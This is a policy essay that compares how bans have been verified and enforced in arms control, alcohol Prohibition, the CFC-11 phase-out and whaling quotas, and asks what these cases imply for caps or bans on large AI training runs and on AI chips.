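The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons. They differ mainly in how compliance is checked.

The biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was among the first to join, and at about the same time began expanding its biological weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The best evidence came from a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about two decades after the convention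 opened for signature.

The convention does not provide for inspectors, and its text would have made their work hard. Laboratories may keep dangerous organisms for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. Inspectors who found anthrax would still have to establish how much there was and why the laboratory had it. Governments negotiated an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

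The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, over 70,000 tonnes, but their record with undeclared weapons is much weaker.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had also dropped chlorine, which it could lawfully own because water treatment needs it. The convention bans a toxic chemical when someone intends it as a weapon, so inspectors can't show a violation just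 by finding a tank of chlorine. After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, around four times as many as Assad had declared.

Having inspectors helped. In Syria they oversaw the removal of most of the chemicals and could say early on that the country's account was incomplete, whereas the Soviet programme, which had no inspectors, ran for years without anyone abroad knowing its scale. But the decisive evidence came from a defector in the Soviet case and from the victims of an attack in Syria.

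### Limited or zero enrichment in Iran

Iran has agreed both to stop enriching uranium and to limit it, so the two kinds of rule can be compared within one country. In October 2003 it promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend all enrichment. It kept making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and argued that the promise didn't cover them. Even a total suspension needed a list of forbidden activities, which a second agreement provided in 2004. The list included building, importing and testing centrifuges. Iran then asked to keep 20 centrifuges for research but dropped the request. It ended the suspension openly in 2005 and 2006.

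The 2015 nuclear deal set limits instead, and resident inspectors had enough access to verify them easily. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, keep up to 300 kg of it in gas form, and run about 5,000 centrifuges. Inspectors measured closely enough to report in November 2016 that Iran had 130.1 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, when the limit was 130. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran announced in July 2019 that it had exceeded the uranium limit, and inspectors confirmed it at once.

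A total ban on enrichment also increases the time a violator would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so a lawful stockpile gives a violator a head start. A partial limit can fail to lengthen this breakout time. In November 2024, Iran prepared to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far short of the 90 percent that counts as weapons grade. In its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024), the Institute for Science and International Security called this easily reversible and expected it to leave the breakout time unchanged, because Iran would keep making 20 percent uranium and installing better centrifuges.

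Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Inspectors last confirmed about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attacks, Iran International reports. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Much of it probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because its plants are too badly damaged.

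Iran may therefore be at zero enrichment, but nobody outside the country can confirm it. In November 2025 it told the IAEA that their latest agreement on inspections was no longer valid (IAEA, 2026). Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites early the next year. The agency later said it could give no information about the stockpile's size or whereabouts, according to All Israel News. The Jerusalem Post says access was almost completely cut off in 2025 and 2026, except for a visit to the Bushehr power station. A 300 kg limit with inspectors present gave other governments far more confidence than a claim of zero enrichment without inspections.

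### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman explain why a government that intends to comply with a weapons agreement may still refuse to let inspectors go everywhere. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn about permitted ones, and the inspectors' government could use that knowledge in a war. A workable agreement has to let inspectors see enough to detect cheating without endangering the country they inspect.

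They put this into a model in which one state could arm in secret while another watches from outside. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watching state detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. G is what the cheater gains by being armed rather than caught. S is the benefit the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and the watching state can offer up to S as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if it is caught, and also if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapons.

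Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 10.

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.22 |
| 70 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 120 | No chance is high enough |

If satellites and spies can't provide the τ an agreement needs, the state has to admit inspectors. If those inspectors would learn too much, the two sides can't agree. A ban can raise τ, because a single sighting of the weapon is stronger evidence of a violation. It can also raise G, because a country that breaks the ban may be the only one with the weapon.

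Naval treaties between the world wars show that a limit can be easy to verify. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers capped the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships and sent no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one, and accepted that other navies might cheat on tonnage by small amounts. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

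The Treaty of Versailles, by contrast, banned Germany from having any air force. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so the Allies had to keep supervisors in Germany. As the supervision ended, the British worried about losing sight of German forces. Germany was already secretly training military pilots in the Soviet Union. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed similar inspections of its own forces, partly because they would have shown France how few munitions Britain had.

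Iraq shows that a ban can fail even when the accused country has stopped breaking it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the CIA had used inspection teams to help people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

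In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to find which make this trade-off worst. They assessed each technology's distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and its integration, which is how widely armies and economies use it. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more unrelated secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
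|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with restricted inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear material | "Dead zone": anti-satellite weapons, modern biotechnology |

Weapons against satellites were in the dead zone in the 1970s. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times to limit them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban. A total ban could have been as short as any other in arms control, but it would not have helped inspectors tell a repair craft from a weapon.

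### Cheating near zero

Inspectors can tolerate small errors under a high limit but not under a total ban. Suppose two countries have 1,500 nuclear warheads each and one secretly builds ten more. The other has little reason to worry, because its own weapons still deter an attack. If both had agreed to have none, ten hidden warheads could decide a war.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued against nuclear abolition partly because no inspection could reliably find the plutonium for a bomb, which would fit in the freezer compartment of a refrigerator. He expected responsible governments to keep some in reserve because they would assume that others were doing the same. In a serious crisis, each would race to rebuild, and whoever finished first could threaten the others or bomb their laboratories. He concluded that abolition would leave a "nervous world" in which any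 war could become nuclear.

However, hiding plutonium is easier than hiding a usable arsenal. An arsenal needs people to guard and maintain it, build the warheads and prepare missiles or aircraft to deliver them, and any of these people could talk. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons, and after it disclosed them in 1993, IAEA inspectors checked old production records and found no sign that any material was missing. But South Africa wanted inspectors to believe it. The Stimson Center similarly suggests that verification could reduce doubts to a tolerable level when countries have good relations, but can't replace those relations.

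This argument implies that verification of a ban must meet a higher standard, not that any given weapon is harder to find. The Plan A team's worry about chips hidden before a dismantling treaty follows the same reasoning.

### What carries over to AI

The missile treaties suggest that an AI ban is easy to verify only if nothing legal closely resembles what is banned. Krueger's proposed ban on making AI chips comes close to meeting that condition, though governments would still have to distinguish AI chips from phone chips. A ban on large training runs that leaves data centres in place is more like Votkinsk, because inspectors would have to examine legal work too, as they would under a cap.

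Russia split its testing of the 9M729 missile's forbidden capability into two series that each looked permissible, much as a developer could split a training run to stay under a compute cap. The INF Treaty's history is a reason to continue inspections for as long as the rule lasts, and the Soviet biological weapons programme supports MIRI's plan to protect whistleblowers.

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. This is weaker than a cap, because both countries could keep training larger models, but it would reduce surprise. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had done, and those records could reveal how a company trains its models. Better AI helps analysts detect cheating, but it also helps them extract secrets from the same data. Domestic opponents could then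 use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

The gate sensor at Votkinsk is a partial answer, since it checked one fact about a missile without revealing the rest. Daley mentions cryptographic hardware that could do something similar for chips, though both sides would have to trust it.

Daley also warns that the analogy applies to method, not strategy. Some nuclear treaties lasted because both sides accepted rough equality and neither could escape retaliation. A country that expects a lead in AI to become a permanent advantage has no such reason to hold back. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G may be so large that no chance of detection would deter cheating.

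Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison altogether. They argue that treaties work by counting weapons and capping the total, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

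They are right about uses and finished models, but they go too far in saying that computing power can't be inspected or capped. They instead propose strict export controls on chips, including chips already sold, and governments can't enforce those without tracking where the chips are. Enforcing a FLOP limit also doesn't require knowing what a model is for. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar ambiguity by banning conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, so inspectors never had to prove which warhead a missile carried. As a result, both countries gave up conventional missiles they might have wanted. An AI cap that applied to every large training run would likewise forbid some harmless and valuable ones.

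Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be in use everywhere. Their forecast concerns controls on military applications, and their 24 technologies exclude the means of production and components such as microprocessors, so the evidence doesn't directly test a treaty on chips. A rule that covers both civilian and military training removes much of the need to distinguish them, but not the fear of exposing secrets, since the same data centres may serve banks, laboratories and armies.

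Where Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on a technology to fail, they suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, because others can observe the effects of an action. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Vaynman and Volpe accept that governments can respond to violations of such rules only after the damage is done.

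## What does alcohol prohibition show about enforcing a simple ban?

Unlike an arms treaty, which binds governments, a ban on something ordinary people buy has to work against every seller and customer. The most famous attempt is US Prohibition, the constitutional ban on the alcohol trade that lasted from January 1920 to December 1933.

### From one sentence to a statute

In a single sentence, the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. It did not define "intoxicating" or forbid anyone to buy or drink alcohol. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) is the fullest official account of what followed. It points out that, without a definition, officials would have had to prove that each drink was intoxicating, which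 depends on how much someone drinks and on their body.

The U.S. *National Prohibition Act* (1919), usually called the Volstead Act, defined any drink with at least 0.5 percent alcohol as intoxicating. A chemist could check that, but the limit was far below the strength that makes people drunk, and it angered many who had only wanted to close the saloons. The Act runs to more than 15 dense pages, largely because alcohol also has lawful uses. The aims listed in its title include both prohibiting intoxicating drinks and ensuring an ample supply of alcohol for science and industry.

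### How the exemptions leaked

Brewers could still sell "near beer" with less than 0.5 percent alcohol. They usually made it by brewing ordinary beer and then removing the alcohol, so breweries lawfully held large tanks of full-strength beer. To cheat, an employee only had to run a hose from a tank to the near-beer kegs. Inspectors visited the breweries but did not stay. Revoking a dishonest brewer's permit could make enforcement harder, because inspectors then needed a search warrant and could hardly gather the evidence for one without going inside.

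Industrial alcohol was the main source of bootleg liquor in the mid-1920s. Manufacturers had to add chemicals that made it undrinkable, but a skilled chemist could usually remove them. Fewer than 30 companies produced the alcohol, at about 50 plants, and by 1930 officials controlled that stage fairly well. Most of the leaks were among the businesses that bought or treated it. Estimates of the amount diverted in the year to June 1930, after controls had tightened, range from 9 million to 15 million proof gallons (gallons of spirit at 50 percent alcohol).

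Doctors with a permit could prescribe a patient a pint of spirits every ten days if they believed "in good faith" that it would help. In 1921 Congress limited each doctor to 100 prescriptions in 90 days. Some drugstores bought books of signed prescriptions and used them to cover ordinary sales. Sellers could supply sacramental wine only to clergy and church officers, on a signed application. People also abused that exemption at times, though the commission saw no serious problem by 1931.

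The home was the hardest place to police. Congress exempted "nonintoxicating" cider and fruit juice made for household use, and some federal courts held that the 0.5 percent limit did not apply to them. A jury then had to decide in each case whether the wine was intoxicating, even though Congress had defined that word for the main rule. The government largely gave up policing home winemaking. Agents also could not search a private home unless someone sold liquor there or used part of it for business.

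Some products needed no exemption because they contained no alcohol. Anyone could sell wort, the liquid that becomes beer when yeast is added. Output of corn sugar grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929, and the commission believed that most of it went into illegal whisky. Corn sugar producers therefore had a financial interest in weak enforcement.

Violators also switched to other sources of alcohol when officials closed one off. As controls on industrial alcohol improved after 1926, illegal distilleries became the main source. Federal agents seized 2,375 stills in 1913. By 1929, federal and state officers together were seizing more than 28,000 a year, but the number in operation did not seem to fall.

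### Agents, money and courts

The federal prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930, about one for every 43,000 Americans. Its budget rose from $7.1 million in 1921 to $15 million in 1930, roughly a tenth of which went to narcotics. The Coast Guard and customs service helped, but in the mid-1920s only about 280 men patrolled some 3,700 miles of land border.

Many agents were unsuitable. When Congress made them take civil service examinations in 1927, 59 percent of those who took them failed. Between 1920 and mid-1930 the service dismissed 1,604 people for offences such as bribery, extortion and theft, about one for every 11 it had appointed. The commission thought that other cases had gone undetected.

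Federal courts convicted 17,962 people under the Act in the year to June 1921 and 37,018 in the year to June 1926. To clear the backlog of cases, prosecutors offered light penalties in return for guilty pleas. By 1930, more than eight-ninths of convictions came from guilty pleas. In three crowded city districts, only 4 to 6 percent of convictions led to imprisonment. State courts could be even more lenient. In St. Louis in 1926, they jailed four of the 487 people convicted of minor liquor offences.

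Criminal organisations treated these penalties as a business cost, paying their employees' fines and supporting the families of those in prison. Smugglers could make a profit if one boatload in five got through. In the inspection game described earlier, this means a successful trip was worth at least four times what a failed one cost, so agents would have had to stop more than 80 percent of the boats to deter smugglers.

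A larger budget would presumably have helped, and the commission recommended 60 percent more agents, but lack of money doesn't seem to fully explain the poor enforcement. Virginia supported Prohibition strongly, funded its own enforcement staff and worked well with federal officials, yet drunkenness arrests in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years. Kansas had banned alcohol for half a century, and enforcement was still poor in its second-largest city. Other states stopped helping, including New York, which repealed its own prohibition law in 1923 and left federal agents to police the country's largest city mostly by themselves.

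### How much people drank

Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so economists have to infer drinking from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. It estimates that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent of that level within several years.

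These indicators can mislead. Cirrhosis deaths fall fairly soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, but renewed drinking may take years or decades to kill anyone, so deaths can stay low while consumption recovers. Arrests depend on how many drunk people the police choose to arrest, which may change when the law does. This affects city records as well as national totals.

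Later work found smaller effects. Many states had banned alcohol before 1920, so *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) could compare states to separate the effects of different laws. It found that the constitutional ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20 percent and that the state bans had done very little. Federal measures that preceded the ban may have caused some of the earlier fall in deaths. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One possible reason is that illegal sellers paid no taxes and ignored regulations, so their costs may not have risen much.

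Miron worked on all three studies, so their disagreement comes more from data and methods than from rival camps. The price evidence is also inconsistent. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites price increases of 270 percent for spirits and more than 700 percent for beer, which do not suggest that illegal sellers had low costs. It attributes the difference to concealment, since whisky is much less bulky than beer for the same amount of alcohol. On that account, the ban pushed sellers toward spirits because they were harder to detect.

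Prohibition was much better at closing saloons, which operated openly, than at stopping private drinking. Saloons needed a street entrance and regular customers, so police could find them easily. Illegal bars replaced many of them, but the commission still counted the end of the open saloon as the ban's great achievement. Industrial employers also reported fewer absences after weekends.

### Was licensing easier to enforce?

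After repeal in December 1933, the states took over most alcohol regulation. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller who had once supported Prohibition, had commissioned a plan from Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott. Their 1933 book, *Toward Liquor Control*, recommended that states run the shops that sold spirits, because a public shop has no owner who profits from selling more. It also recommended making weak beer easier to buy and keeping taxes low enough at first to undercut bootleggers. For states that preferred private sellers, it described a licensing system. About a third of the states set up monopolies, and the others issued licences.

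Americans had seen before Prohibition that licensing could fail. Brewers and wholesalers owned or controlled most saloons and pressed them to sell as much as possible. Saloonkeepers openly broke the rules on sales and corrupted the police. When officials tried to cancel a licence, the brewer often paid for the saloon's lawyers. After repeal, many states therefore restricted producers' control over bars, so that licence holders would have more to lose and less help in fighting to keep their licences.

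Legal alcohol made enforcement easier mainly by taking away the bootleggers' customers. Most people would rather buy a labelled bottle from a shop than risk poison from an illegal still. Officials had a list of licensed premises to inspect and could easily prove that someone was selling without a licence. Where taxes were high or local bans remained, illegal distillers stayed in business, and federal agents were still destroying thousands of stills a year in the 1950s.

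However, the comparison makes licensing look better than it should, because the new laws prohibited much less. They were meant to prevent disorder and sales to children, while the Volstead Act was meant to prevent drinking. Violations fall when most drinkers' purchases become legal. An AI licence would reduce evasion in the same way only if the licensed models gave people what they wanted. They might satisfy a company that needs a good coding assistant, but not a government that wants a decisive lead over its rivals, because the licence is supposed to prevent such a lead.

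### A gas that anyone can measure

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, and it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to end production of CFC-11 and other CFCs by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the supply, and they had substitutes to sell. Smugglers still evaded the treaty in the 1990s by bringing newly made CFCs into the United States labelled as recycled gas, which was legal to import.

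Scientists can check compliance with the ban on CFC-11 by sampling the air. In May 2018 a team led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so the scientists had to detect the increase on top of more than 50,000 tonnes a year of legal emissions.

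Scientists could not identify the culprits from the global figures. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 companies confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In May 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Chinese officials inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the violation.

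Enforcement succeeded here, but slowly. The increase began around 2013, and scientists took about five years to report it and another year to find much of its source. That was fast enough for the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but a large forbidden training run could be over in four months.

### Counting whales

The International Whaling Commission set annual quotas for Antarctic whaling from the 1940s, and each country reported its own catch. Between 1948 and 1973, Soviet fleets killed about 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere and reported fewer than 3,000. Worldwide, they left roughly 180,000 whales out of their reports. Other governments learned the scale of the underreporting only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russian scientists published the true records.

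The Soviet fleets broke bans as well as quotas, so their record doesn't prove that quotas are harder to enforce. Right whales had full legal protection, and the fleets killed more than 3,000 of them. Because crews could lawfully hunt other species, a whaling ship's presence didn't prove a violation, and usually only the people on board knew which whales they had killed. The false reporting largely ended after 1972, when whaling countries began to put foreign observers on one another's ships. That was a decade before the commission voted for a general moratorium, so much of the improvement that might be credited to the moratorium was due to the observers.

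The moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in the 1985–86 season, made enforcement simpler because any fleet hunting whales for sale now needed a legal justification. Norway was not bound by the moratorium because it had formally objected. Japan used an exemption for scientific research to kill hundreds of whales a year, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research, and in 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

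Legal whale meat also made illegal meat somewhat harder to detect. In the 1990s, DNA tests on meat from Japanese shops identified protected species that inspectors could not have recognised by looking at a packet. Whaling had become much less profitable before the moratorium because vegetable and mineral oils had replaced whale oil, so the ban faced far weaker opposition than one in the 1950s would have.

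### Conditions for an enforceable ban on goods

The three cases suggest that four conditions affect enforcement more than the length of the rule does. Enforcement is easier when there are few producers, when buyers have little reason to seek out the banned product, when lawful goods do not resemble it, and when outsiders can measure violations. Large training runs meet some of these conditions, while everyday use of AI meets almost none.

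| Activity | Producers | Demand | Legal look-alikes | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, 1920–1933 | Anyone with sugar, yeast and a still | Millions of drinkers | Near beer, medicine, industrial alcohol, grape juice | Alcohol in a seized bottle, but not total sales |
| CFC-11 | Few companies at first, small illegal plants later | Low, because substitutes exist | Recycled gas, leaks from old foam | Global emissions, with a delay of years |
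| Whaling under quotas | A few national fleets | Strong | Lawful catches of other species | Very little before foreign observers |
| Whaling under the moratorium | A handful of fleets | Weak in most countries | Research whaling | Ships at sea, and DNA in meat |
| AI training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP | A few developers | Very strong among companies and governments | Smaller runs and ordinary computing | Chips, buildings and electricity |
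| Everyday AI use | Anyone with a suitable device | Very widespread | Most other uses of the same model | Little, unless a company hosts the model |

Like early CFC production, training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP involve few producers and depend on specialised factories. Distillers could replace a seized still within days, but nobody can quickly replace a plant that makes advanced AI chips. The resemblance to CFCs weakens as the compute limit falls, and enforcing MIRI's much lower limit would be more like searching for stills in cellars. Better algorithms help violators, much as cheap corn sugar and improved equipment helped distillers.

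Inspectors cannot sample the atmosphere for forbidden AI training as they can for banned CFCs. Data centres draw power and give off heat whether or not they break a rule, and nobody can work out from the world's total electricity use how much went into forbidden training. The closest equivalent is a complete count of chips, compared with what factories have sold. As with CFC-11, a discrepancy would show that something was wrong but not where.

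Demand is the condition least favourable to a training ban. Foam makers who used CFC-11 saved some money on materials, and a substitute was available. A government that expects superintelligence to settle its rivalry with another country has far more to gain from breaking a ban, and smugglers have already found buyers for export-controlled chips. Strong demand also increases the gain from corrupting inspectors, who often failed during Prohibition, when only a share of whisky profits was at stake.

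Exemptions would probably have a large effect on how well a training ban could be enforced. Drafters would face pressure to allow large runs for medicine, defence or safety research, and lawful work would then use the same chips as forbidden work. Industrial alcohol and research whaling suggest that such exemptions are abused less when a few well-known organisations hold them and inspectors remain on site. The history of near beer suggests that revoking permits also carries a risk. If inspectors lose access to a data centre when its operator loses a licence, they will know less about the operators they distrust than about those they trust.

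A ban on everyday AI use would be hard to enforce for most of the same reasons as a ban on home winemaking. Police would have to search homes to find models on personal computers. The AI ban would be harder to enforce in one respect, because drinkers have to keep buying alcohol, which gives police repeated chances to notice, whereas someone who downloads a model once can use it for years.

However, most use-based rules cover businesses such as employers and banks, which operate in the open as saloons did. Violations are also more likely to be reported. Bootleggers and drinkers both wanted the sale, so neither had a reason to report it, but someone unfairly rejected by an employer's AI system does have a reason to go to the authorities, if they know what happened.
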